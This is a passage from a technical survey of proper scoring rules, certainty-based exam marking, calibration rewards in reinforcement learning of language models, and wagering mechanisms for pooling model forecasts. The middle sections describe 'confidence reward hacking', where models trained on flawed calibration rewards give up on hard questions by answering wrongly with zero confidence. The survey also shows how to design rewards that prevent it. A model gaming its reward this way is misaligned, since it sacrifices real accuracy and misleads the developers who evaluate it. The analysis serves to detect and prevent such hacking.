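The exam menu introduced earlier is a repair of this kind. Students can win 1, 2 or 3 marks, at the risk of losing 0, 2 or 6 respectively. Each step up adds one mark to the possible gain, but the first step adds two marks to the possible loss and the second adds four.

The three penalties fit the formula *w*² − *w*, where *w* is the level. If students could choose any level under that formula, including fractions, a student with probability *p* of being right would do best to choose 1/(2(1 − *p*)). This equals 1.5 at *p* = 2/3 and 2.5 at *p* = 0.8, which are the menu's two thresholds, so the best level on the real menu is this number rounded to the nearest whole level, up to 3. A fourth level on the same pattern would add 4 for a right answer, subtract 12 for a wrong one, and be worth choosing above about 86% confidence.

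University College London (UCL) introduced the scheme in 1994. A year later, Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* reported the first data, from 107 anonymous practice sessions on true/false physiology questions. Students were right 56% of the time at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure is within the range where that level is the best choice, so on average the students used the levels as intended. Four sessions showed clear overconfidence at level 3.

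UCL later used the scheme in graded exams. Over six of them, each with about 350 students, Gardner-Medwin found that it raised Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently an exam's questions rank the students, from 0.873 to 0.925. His later analysis of 17 exams gives some evidence that this gain was not just due to the marks also picking up a stable trait such as boldness. Certainty-based marks on half the questions predicted the number correct on the other half slightly better than the number correct on the first half did (correlations of 0.829 and 0.814). Among the weakest third of students, the correlations were 0.460 and 0.428. If the scheme had mostly added boldness, certainty-based marks should have predicted worse.

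The thresholds assume that people maximise their expected marks, and not everyone does. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, studied 334 physiotherapy students on six exams with a similar but finer menu. Students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstated it when they were likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute the understatement to aversion to risk and loss, and the overstatement to a taste for risk. Karlsson and Lunander (2025) tested a continuous scale in a statistics exam and found what looks like the opposite pattern. Students were overconfident when they stated high confidence and underconfident when they stated low confidence.

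These results can both be true. If stated confidence is partly random, it will look too moderate when you sort answers by their actual chance of being right, and too extreme when you sort them by stated confidence. Neither pattern alone shows that students were responding to risk. The UCL exams do suggest that students were somewhat cautious, though. When Gardner-Medwin adjusted scores for poor calibration, 18% of papers gained more than two percentage points for underconfidence and only 3% for overconfidence.

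Small changes to the penalties can also shift the thresholds. The designers of the menu that Wu and colleagues studied rounded one penalty to a whole number and reduced another so that it wouldn't exceed the largest reward. As a result, a student who was 85% sure had an expected score of 15.30 points at one level and 15.25 at the next, when the two should have been equal. The error is tiny, but anyone who designs a menu for an AI agent should recompute the thresholds after rounding, since an optimiser may find differences that students would never notice.

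Students seem to accept the scheme, with some reservations about graded exams. *The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) describes a voluntary revision exam in which 78% found the scheme fair and 94% found it useful, but students would have needed more practice before a graded exam.

The main difficulty with language models is that they often choose the top level. *Check The Scoreboard* found that models stated high confidence on easier question sets and lower confidence on a graduate-level one, so their choices carried some information about difficulty. But a model that always picks level 3 scores an average of 9 × accuracy − 6 per question, so the menu ranks such models exactly as accuracy does. This may be why the menu changed the overall ranking so little.

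### Menus and proper scores

A proper score is a menu with a row for every probability, built from the small bets described in the first section. In the formula that Merkle and Steyvers use, the bet at each threshold *t* carries a weight *ω*(*t*). It improves the score by (1 − *t*)*ω*(*t*) if the event happens and worsens it by *tω*(*t*) if it doesn't. For the logarithmic score, the weight is 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)).

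Certainty-based marking puts all the weight on two thresholds, with a weight of 3 at two-thirds and 5 at 0.8. Moving up from the lowest level to the middle one therefore gains a student 3 × 1/3 = 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 3 × 2/3 = 2 if it is wrong. Moving from the middle level to the highest gains 5 × 0.2 = 1 or loses 5 × 0.8 = 4. These gains and losses match the menu, so the scheme is proper. It is not strictly proper, because a student who is 85% sure should pick the same level as one who is 95% sure. For true/false questions, Gardner-Medwin noted that the six possible marks also rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The menu therefore behaves like a coarse logarithmic score without the infinite penalty.

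An evaluator can turn any menu into a proper score by asking the agent for a probability and then picking the row that maximizes the agent's expected payoff at that probability. The agent can't gain by misreporting, because an honest report already gets it the best row. This works even for the faulty menu with penalties of 1, 2 and 3, where the evaluator would pick the top level for every probability above one half. The resulting score would be proper but not very informative, because it would record only which side of one half the agent was on.

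### When the agent also chooses the answer

So far the agent has had no reason to give an answer it thinks is wrong, but it has one when a score rewards only calibration and the agent chooses both its answer and its confidence in that answer. This matters for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a language model tries many answers and its developers use a reward to make the better ones more likely.

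Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score. If a model is 60% sure of its best answer and reports that confidence, its expected reward is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, its reward is 0. Even when the model is 99% sure, giving its best answer and reporting its true confidence has an expected reward of −0.0099, which is worse than the reward for a deliberately wrong answer.

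The simplest repair adds one point for a correct answer. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right and it states confidence *c*, its expected reward becomes

*p* − [(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The best confidence to report is still *c* = *p*. It gives an expected reward of *p*², which is higher for answers more likely to be right. For the model that is 60% sure, the expected reward is now 0.36 for an honest attempt and 0 for giving up.

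A smaller bonus, or equivalently a heavier calibration penalty, isn't enough. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. In every row, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Reward | 30% sure | 60% sure | 90% sure | Giving up pays when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | below 1 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | never |
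| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | below 0.50 |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | below about 0.65 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this kind of giving up "confidence reward hacking", and they give a general test for whether a reward allows it. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model whose chance of being right is *c* expects *cf*(*c*) + (1 − *c*)*g*(*c*). The derivative of this is

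*f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*) + [*cf*′(*c*) + (1 − *c*)*g*′(*c*)].

The part in square brackets is zero whenever honest confidence is optimal, since otherwise the model could raise its expected score by slightly changing its stated confidence. So the value of a slightly better answer is *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*). Under a proper score, as confidence rises, *f* never falls and *g* never rises, so the gap is smallest at zero confidence. If a right answer at zero confidence scores at least as high as a wrong one, the model never gains by making its answer worse.

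With the pure Brier reward, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a one-point bonus for right answers is exactly enough to close the gap. With the logarithmic score, a right answer at zero confidence earns minus infinity, which no finite bonus can offset. The squared-loss stake rule passes the test because a stake of zero earns nothing whether the answer is right or wrong. Certainty-based marking also passes, since at level 1 a right answer earns one mark and a wrong one earns none.

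*Beyond Binary Rewards* had already proved that a bounded proper score becomes safe with a large enough fixed bonus for correctness. The test by Tan and colleagues also covers bonuses that vary with confidence. They also show that every reward that passes the test is an average of the answer-or-abstain menu from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* over many thresholds, plus constants that don't favour wrong answers.

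For example, if every threshold *t* has equal weight, a right answer earns *c* and a wrong one earns *c* + ln(1 − *c*). If the weight is 2(1 − *t*), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*², which is the correctness-minus-Brier reward. Training a model on that reward in effect combines scoring rules with different penalties for errors, giving more weight to those with smaller penalties.

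### Training with the repaired reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested the correctness-minus-Brier reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The training questions came from HotpotQA and require facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

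| Training reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone, with a reward that did not penalize overconfidence, was wrong 37% of the time, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37. Stating 100% confidence in every answer would produce the same scores.

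The Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Much of that improvement came from lowering confidence in general. A model with 62.1% accuracy that assigned 62.1% confidence to every answer would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model's score of 0.21 is better than that, so it learned something about which of its answers were reliable, but less than the fall from 0.37 suggests.

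Results were similar after training on maths problems, where calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy hardly changed (72.9% and 72.7%). The reward mattered much more than the instructions. Prompting the correctness-only HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The model's calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. Its calibration error there was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-only model but still large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same basic reward and adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning to the confidence it states at the end.

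### What models did under hackable rewards

Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, with rewards that passed their test and rewards that failed it. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies. The first three columns are from a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and the last two from separate sets of maths problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
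|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Minus Brier | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy was practically zero on every dataset under both the pure Brier reward and the pure logarithmic reward. With twice the Brier penalty, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. This roughly matches the theory, because on harder questions the model's chance of being right is more likely to be below 50%, where giving up earns a higher expected reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

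Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost nothing on DeepMath but hardly changed it on the hard BigMath problems. Yet many of the BigMath problems must have been below the 50% mark, because the correctness-only model was right just 32% of the time. A model trained on a hackable reward can score higher by giving up, but it may not learn to do so, and Tan and colleagues leave open when it does.

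A fall in accuracy doesn't prove hacking either. When trained with the reward that weights all thresholds equally, the model got only 33% of easy DeepMath problems right, compared with 53% when rewarded for correctness alone. But that reward passes the paper's test, so giving up can't have been the best policy under it, and the drop must have some other cause, such as less effective training. Answers like "Unknown" at zero confidence are more direct evidence of hacking.

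An evaluator who checks only calibration would miss that a model has given up on hard questions. A model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence has a perfect Brier score and no calibration error. Evaluators can detect the problem by comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained on correctness alone, separately for easy and hard questions, because overall accuracy can rise during training even while the model abandons the hardest ones. Sometimes a developer would rather have "I don't know" than an answer with a 40% chance of being right. A reward with a threshold can then be sensible, as long as the developer chose the threshold deliberately.

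Very low confidence values cause most of the trouble with the logarithmic score, so limiting them can help. Tan and colleagues allowed 101 confidence levels, the lowest about 0.5%. When they scaled the logarithmic term down to about a fifth of its usual size, giving up was no longer advantageous at any level the model could state, and accuracy stayed close to what training on correctness alone achieved. Limiting the levels does little harm to honesty because, under a proper score, the model's best choice is one of the two levels on either side of its true belief.

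Rewards that pass the test can still push a model's errors in different directions. Under correctness minus Brier, stating *c* instead of *p* lowers the expected reward by (*c* − *p*)², so overstating and understating by the same amount are penalized equally. The equal-weight reward penalizes overconfidence more. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. A model that always stated its exact belief would avoid both penalties, but real models err in both directions. When Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards that pass at least the weak form of their test, those with milder penalties for overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models, and correctness alone produced the most overconfident.

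## Betting pools that pay for accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe, but an evaluator who pays in money has to fund the rewards. A wagering mechanism avoids that cost. Each agent submits a forecast and puts a stake of its choosing into a common pot. After the event, the operator divides the pot according to accuracy, so worse forecasters pay better ones. In theory, this produces honest probabilities, but the operator learns very little from the stakes.

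### From equal stakes to weighted scores

Kilgour and Gerchak published an early rule of this kind in 2004. Every agent takes on the same liability and receives its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. An agent can't change the others' scores, so it maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief.

Under the rule, agents can't choose their stakes, and they can gain by entering more than once. In a pool of three, an agent that scores above the others' average makes a third more profit if it enters twice with the same forecast.

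Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, solved both problems with the weighted-score mechanism. An agent that stakes *m* and scores *s* receives

*m*(1 + *s* − *S*),

where *S* is the average score of everyone in the pool, including the agent, weighted by stake. Its profit is therefore *m*(*s* − *S*). The operator can use any strictly proper score that runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The examples here use one minus the Brier score.

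Suppose one agent reports 0.8 and stakes 10, and another reports 0.6 and stakes 30.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's score | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Second agent's score | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Stake-weighted average | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| First agent's profit | 10 × 0.09 = +0.9 | 10 × −0.21 = −2.1 |
| Second agent's profit | 30 × −0.03 = −0.9 | 30 × 0.07 = +2.1 |

The first agent would have had the same profit or loss if it had bought three contracts from the second at 70 cents each, halfway between their forecasts. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that in any pool using the Brier score, every pair of agents in effect makes a bet at the midpoint of their two forecasts. The bet is larger when their stakes are larger or their forecasts are further apart. On average, the agent whose forecast is closer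 to the true probability wins money from the other.

### Seven properties and two short proofs

The 2008 paper lists seven properties that a pool should have and proves that the weighted-score mechanism has all of them.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Budget balance | The operator neither makes nor loses money, whatever happens |
| Anonymity | Payouts depend on reports and stakes, not on who made them |
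| Truthfulness | An agent's expected payout is highest when it reports its true belief |
| Normality | If one agent's change of report raises its own expected payout, nobody else's expected payout rises |
| Sybilproofness | Splitting a stake among several accounts with the same report, or merging such accounts, changes nobody's total |
| Individual rationality | An agent that reports honestly doesn't expect to lose money, judged by its own belief |
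| Monotonicity | A larger stake increases an expected profit and also increases an expected loss |

Budget balance follows from the formula. Total profit is the sum of each stake times its score, minus *S* times the total staked. *S* is that sum divided by the total staked, so total profit is zero.

For truthfulness, let *b* be the total that the other agents stake and *v* the stake-weighted average of their scores. Then *S* = (*ms* + *bv*)/(*m* + *b*), and the agent's profit is

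*m*(*s* − *S*) = [*mb*/(*m* + *b*)] × (*s* − *v*).

The agent's report affects only *s*, and the part in square brackets is positive, so the agent maximizes its expected profit by maximizing its expected score. Under a strictly proper score, it does this by reporting its true belief, whatever the others report and however much anyone stakes. In the example, the part in square brackets is 7.5 for the first agent. If that agent believes the event has an 80% chance, it expects a profit of 0.30 by reporting 0.8 and 0.225 by reporting 0.9.

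### Why no other rule has the first five properties

Lambert and colleagues also prove that any mechanism with smooth payouts and the first five properties must be a weighted-score mechanism.

The proof first uses truthfulness and normality to rule out any interaction between two agents' reports. When agent A reports honestly, its own expected payout under its belief is at a maximum and, by normality, everyone else's is at a minimum. A small change in A's report therefore has no first-order effect on anyone's expected payout, whatever agent B reports. So the cross-derivative of any payout, which measures how the effect of A's report depends on B's, must average zero under A's belief and, by the same argument, under B's. For a yes/no event, the cross-derivative takes one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and two numbers can average zero under two different probabilities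 only if both are zero. Each payout is therefore a proper score for the agent's own report minus separate proper scores for the others' reports.

When all stakes are equal, anonymity makes the terms the same for everyone and budget balance fixes their relative size, so only Kilgour and Gerchak's rule remains. Sybilproofness then extends the rule to unequal stakes, because an agent that stakes 30 must get the same total as three agents that stake 10 each on the same report. Any set of stakes can be approximated by multiples of some small unit, so smoothness extends the rule to all other stakes.

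The operator can still choose which proper score to use, and may let it depend on the total staked. The 2014 paper shows that the Brier score is the only option, apart from a scale factor, if an agent's expected payout must rise whenever its forecast moves closer to the true probability.

### What the stake does not reveal

The proof of truthfulness says nothing about how much an agent should stake. Let *A* be the agent's expected advantage, meaning its expected score minus the expected stake-weighted average of the others' scores. Its expected profit is

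*am*/(*m* + *b*), where *a* = *bA*.

If the expected advantage is positive, the expected profit keeps rising with *m*, but more and more slowly. The first agent in the example has an expected advantage of 0.04, by its own belief. It expects a profit of 0.30 from a stake of 10, 0.60 from a stake of 30 and 0.92 from a stake of 100. Its expected profit stays below 1.20 however much it stakes. Because each extra unit still adds a little, a risk-neutral agent stakes either all it can or nothing, as with bets at fixed odds, and an advantage of 0.001 leads to the same stake as one of 0.5.

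Even an agent's choice between staking everything and staking nothing may carry no information. Lambert and colleagues designed the mechanism for agents with immutable beliefs, who would keep their probabilities even after seeing everyone else's. Under the Brier score, an agent with belief *p* expects someone who reports *r* to score (*p* − *r*)² worse than it will. Since this difference can't be negative, the agent always expects to at least break even, and it expects a profit whenever anyone disagrees with it.

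In the example, both agents expect to gain 0.30, although their profits must add up to zero. The more extreme an agent's view, the more it expects to gain. If the first agent assigned the event a 99% probability, it would expect a profit of about 1.14, but if the true probability were 60%, it would lose 1.14 on average. Its forecast would be honest and its stake as large as possible, so an evaluator who took the stake as a sign of knowledge would be badly misled.

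This doesn't contradict the theory, which treats the stake as a budget, not a message. The 2008 paper assumes that agents decide their stakes before their forecasts. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out that all-or-nothing stakes are of little use for weighting forecasts. They propose a payout rule, WALLA, under which the best stake is proportional to expected advantage.

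### Agents that learn from each other

Immutable beliefs are an extreme assumption, but in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues consider them more realistic than the opposite extreme, in which rational agents who start with the same beliefs would refuse to bet against each other. Their example is an advertising exchange where companies' machine-learning systems bet within milliseconds on whether a user will buy something, with no time to study one another's forecasts.

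The 2014 paper by Lambert and colleagues examines the opposite case. Its agents share the same starting beliefs, receive different private information and get some enjoyment from betting. An agent that suspects others know more may now decline to bet. If stakes don't depend on what each agent happens to learn, poorly informed agents stake nothing or the minimum, and well-informed ones stake the maximum. The stake then indicates how well informed an agent is, but it takes only two or three values. If stakes do depend on what each agent learns, intermediate amounts can also be optimal.

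Agents in this setting no longer always do best by reporting their true beliefs. The paper gives an example with three agents. One knows nothing and stakes 1 for fun, and another always knows the outcome and stakes 10. The third sometimes learns that the event won't happen, and stakes 10 only then. The uninformed agent believes the event has a 50% chance, but its best report is about 49.4%. This is because its report affects its payout more when the pool is large, and the pool tends to be larger when the event won't happen. The bias is small and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of participants.

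If agents get no enjoyment from betting, the operator may have to pay them to take part. It can do this by joining the pool with its own forecast and stake. Agents that don't expect to beat that forecast then have no reason to enter, and on average the operator loses money only to agents that beat it. An evaluator could use a market price as its forecast, so that the subsidy goes to agents that improve on the market.

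### Guaranteed profit when others disagree

An agent can also make money in a weighted-score pool without knowing anything about the event. Suppose a third agent joins the two in the example and reports 0.65, the stake-weighted average of their forecasts. It scores 0.8775 if the event happens and 0.5775 if it doesn't, while the other two average 0.87 and 0.57. The newcomer is 0.0075 ahead either way, so with a stake of 40 it makes a profit of 0.15.

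Chen and colleagues call this arbitrage and show that a range of reports guarantees a profit whenever the other agents disagree. In this example, the range runs from about 0.640 to 0.655. Under the Brier score, the guaranteed lead from reporting the average equals the stake-weighted variance of the others' forecasts. If half the money is on 0.2 and half on 0.8, reporting 0.5 gives a lead of 0.09. Agents don't see each other's forecasts before they report, so a newcomer would have to guess the range. That might not be hard for an agent that competes against the same few models on hundreds of questions.

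Chen and colleagues' no-arbitrage mechanism compares an agent's score with the score of an average of the others' forecasts, instead of with the average of their scores. The newcomer then earns nothing by reporting 0.65, and any other report loses money under one of the two outcomes. The mechanism is still truthful, but it is no longer normal and its budget no longer balances exactly. The operator can keep money that participants would otherwise have received when their forecasts disagreed.

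A group can also exploit disagreement among its members. If the first two agents in the example both report 0.65 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, their combined stake-weighted score improves under either outcome, at the expense of anyone else in the pool. The 2008 paper's claim that a group does best when all its members are honest assumes that the group judges its total payout by a single belief. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) studies payments that keep each expert in a group honest and remove the gain from this kind of collusion.

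### Capped returns and unused stakes

Scores in a weighted-score pool run from 0 to 1, so no agent can beat the average score by more than 1 or make a profit larger than its stake. By the uniqueness theorem, the same cap applies to every mechanism with the first five properties. In an ordinary betting market, a winning contract bought at 10 cents makes a profit of 900%, so the pool offers much less to an agent good at spotting underpriced long shots.

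Actual gains and losses are usually far below the cap. In the example, the first agent could lose at most 21% of its stake and the second 3%. An agent that reports anything other than 0% or 100% always gets part of its stake back. The nominal stake therefore greatly overstates the risk, and an ROI calculated on it will be close to zero even for an excellent forecaster.

Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, see a wasted opportunity when agents have money left over and would both welcome a further bet. A mechanism that leaves no such bets is called Pareto optimal. They proved that no mechanism without randomness can be Pareto optimal and truthful while also giving every agent a reason to take part and never costing the operator money. Their own mechanism treats stakes as budgets for buying contracts in an auction. It gets close to Pareto optimality,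 and no dishonest report does better than an honest one, though some may do equally well.

Randomness offers a way around this result. The 2008 paper suggests flipping a coin to choose between the usual score and a cruder one that gives 1 for being on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. The crude score puts more money at risk, while the usual score keeps honest reporting strictly best. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) goes further with a lottery, in which each agent gets tickets in proportion to its weighted-score payout and one ticket wins the whole pot. If the event in the example happens, the first agent gets a 27.25% chance of winning all 40 instead of a payout of 10.9. If it doesn't, the agent gets a 19.75% chance instead of a payout of 7.9.

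Expected payouts stay the same, so the lottery keeps the original mechanism's incentives, but everyone except the winner loses their whole stake. The lottery would be a poor choice for an evaluator who wants to judge agents by their profits, because the first agent's chance of winning the pot depends only slightly on whether its forecast was good, and the draw adds a great deal of luck. Chen and colleagues suggest running the lottery only some of the time. They also describe a version that pairs agents at random and scores each one against a deliberately noisy copy of the outcome, with a correction that makes the score right on average. This version puts whole stakes at risk with less variance than the lottery.

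*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, by Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), presents a betting mechanism that uses randomness to hide each agent's report. If the budget balanced exactly, the other agents could add up their own profits and work out the remaining agent's profit, so the mechanism balances the budget only on average. It also reduces expected profits, to about 63% of their usual size at one plausible privacy setting.

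Parimutuel betting, in which winners share the pot in proportion to their stakes, does not cap returns. The 2008 paper combines it with proper scores by giving each agent a share of the pot proportional to its stake times its score. Returns remain uncapped, but truthfulness, normality and individual rationality all fail. In the two-agent example, an agent that believes the probability is 80% does best by reporting about 72% instead, which raises its expected profit from 0.09 to 0.17.

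Even in a large pool, this rule can give agents a reason to misreport, because the total it divides by depends on the outcome. Lambert and colleagues consider the rule approximately truthful in large pools, though, because a small agent has hardly any influence on that total. If everyone else reports 0.6, their average score is 0.84 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, so the same score earns a larger share of the pot when it doesn't. Even a tiny agent that believes the event is 80% likely should then report about 75%. Under the Brier score, the bias disappears only when the stake-weighted average forecast is close to 50%.

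Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, analyse an older scheme in which a proxy places the best parimutuel bet for each agent, given everyone else's bets. The scheme is Pareto optimal and becomes truthful as the number of agents grows, but agents in small pools can gain by misreporting.

The table, based mostly on a comparison by Chen and colleagues, shows which properties each mechanism keeps.

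| Mechanism | Budget balances | Honesty is best | Pareto optimal | No riskless profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Exactly | Strictly | No | No |
| No-arbitrage | Operator may gain | Strictly | No | Yes |
| Double clinching auction | Exactly | Weakly | Nearly | Yes |
| Parimutuel consensus | Exactly | Only in large pools | Yes | Yes |
| Private weighted score | On average | Strictly | No | Yes |
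| Lottery on weighted scores | Exactly | Strictly | Yes | Yes |

### When winnings become the next stake

The pools described so far each cover one event. If agents must carry their payouts into the next pool as stakes, the stakes come to reflect past accuracy. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to connect wagering with online learning, in which a learner repeatedly combines the advice of several forecasters and adjusts their weights after each outcome.

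Each forecaster's share of the total weight serves as its stake. The weights always add up to 1 because the pool balances its budget. Let *π* be a forecaster's weight, *ℓ* its Brier score (so lower is better) and *L* the weighted average Brier score of all forecasters. The next weight is

*π*[1 − *η*(*ℓ* − *L*)],

where *η* is the fraction of its weight that each forecaster has to stake. If *η* is 1, this is exactly the weighted-score payout. The two agents in the example start with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and if the event happens, the first agent's weight rises to 0.2725.

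A forecaster that stakes all its weight can lose most of it on a single poor forecast if the others did well, and winning it back takes a long time. The method therefore uses an *η* no greater than one half.

The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single forecaster in hindsight. Freeman and colleagues bound it as follows. Suppose *K* forecasters start with equal weights. After *T* events, the best one's weight is 1/*K* multiplied by all its update factors, and this can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives a regret of at most ln *K*/*η* + *ηT*. Setting *η* to √(ln *K*/*T*) minimizes this bound, making it 2√(*T* ln *K*). With ten forecasters, regret is at most 0.096 per event over 1,000 events and 0.030 over 10,000.

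The standard method, multiplicative weights, multiplies each weight by 1 − *ηℓ* and then divides by the new total. The division breaks truthfulness because the total depends on the outcome. Suppose *η* is 0.5 and there are three equally weighted forecasters, two of whom report 0% while the third believes 50%. If the event happens, the other two lose weight and the third gains a larger share, so a low loss matters more to the third forecaster in that case. Its best report is therefore about 53%. *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, a 2024 paper on truthful learning, gives the general condition that a forecaster maximizes its expected weight by being honest if its next weight depends linearly on its loss under a proper score.

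The truthful method loses little accuracy in practice. On data from a forecasting contest run by the news site FiveThirtyEight, it had almost the same regret as multiplicative weights. However, it can't match the best known guarantee for the Brier score. Under that score, Hedge, another standard method, has regret that doesn't grow with the number of events. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, published in 2023, extends the truthful method to learners that choose several forecasters at once.

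Learning is harder when the learner sees only the forecast of the agent it picks each round. Freeman and colleagues' method for this case has regret that grows as *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, proved that the method's regret does grow this fast in the worst case, so a better proof could not improve the rate.

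Truthful reporting here also depends on each forecaster caring only about its weight in the next round. A forecaster that plans further ahead might accept a lower weight now to have more influence later. Freeman and colleagues adapted a rule from forecasting competitions that keeps such forecasters honest. The rule's average regret fell over time in simulations, but they didn't prove that it always does.

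In these repeated pools, an agent's stake is a weight that summarizes its accuracy on past events, which makes it much harder to inflate than a stake the agent chooses. But the weight is the same for every question in a round, so an agent that has learned something important about one event can't show this by staking more on that event.

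## Making the stake reveal expected advantage

Keeping each language model's weight fixed across questions works poorly if one model is strong in medicine and another in law, or if only one has found the relevant document. Evidence is mixed on whether weighting models by their stated confidence works better. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) found that a council of models was right 73.2% of the time under confidence-weighted voting, no better than under plain voting. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) did find a gain, in a small test that sampled one model 16 times per prompt. Models can also exaggerate their stated confidence without penalty.

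WALLA, the rule by Luo and colleagues, puts a price on it. Each model submits a forecast and a stake, and the operator averages the forecasts using the stakes as weights. Once the outcome is known, each model's net payout is

*w*(*s* − *b* − *cw*),

where *w* is its stake, *s* its score under a proper scoring rule (higher is better), *b* a baseline computed only from the other agents' forecasts and stakes, and *c* a positive cost parameter.

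### The best stake

Let *A* be the agent's expected advantage, the expected value of *s* − *b*. If it stakes *w*, its expected payout is *wA* − *cw*². The derivative with respect to *w* is *A* − 2*cw*, so the best stake is *A*/(2*c*), which gives an expected payout of *A*²/(4*c*). If *A* is negative, the best stake is zero. Because the cost grows with the square of the stake, much as losses did in the repaired rule for a single agent, an agent with a larger advantage stakes more, rather than staking all or nothing as it would in a weighted-score pool.

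The experiments in the paper set *c* to ½, which makes the best stake equal to the expected advantage. They score forecasts on yes/no questions as one minus the Brier score. Suppose an event looks 50% likely, but one of two agents has a hint that makes it 90% likely. The other agent knows how strong the hint is but not which way it points. The informed agent expects a score of 0.91 and the uninformed one 0.75, so the informed agent stakes 0.16 and expects a payout of 0.0128. Its expected payout would be 0.0096 if it staked 0.08, and zero if it staked 0.32. The uninformed agent expects to score 0.16 lower than its rival, so it stakes nothing and the combined forecast is 90%. With equal weights, the combined forecast would have been 70%.

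(Strictly, the baseline is undefined if everyone else stakes zero. The models in the experiments can't do this, because the function that produces their stakes only approaches zero.)

### Honest forecasts and learned stakes

As in a weighted-score pool, the agent's forecast affects only *s*, so for any positive stake it does best by reporting its true belief.

Under WALLA, an agent's best report is still its own belief, even if it learns from the others' forecasts. The multiplier on its lead is its own stake. The others' forecasts may well be correlated with the outcome, but they enter through *b*, which the agent's report can't change. If the agent revises its belief from 80% to 70% after reading them, its best report is 70%. This doesn't hold in a weighted-score pool, because the multiplier there depends on everyone's stakes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) found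 a similar weakness in competition rules that are truthful only for agents who treat other reports as uninformative.

The derivation assumes only that the agent knows how far ahead of the baseline it can expect to be, so the formula for the best stake works even if the forecast is dishonest or inaccurate. A small model can therefore keep its forecasts as they are and learn where they tend to beat the others.

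A model can do this from its own payouts, without seeing anyone else's forecast. Dividing the payout by the stake and adding *cw* recovers its lead, *s* − *b*. If *c* = 0.5 and a model staked 0.20 and received 0.03, its lead was 0.03/0.20 + 0.10 = 0.25, so with hindsight it should have staked 0.25.

### Two baselines and a deficit

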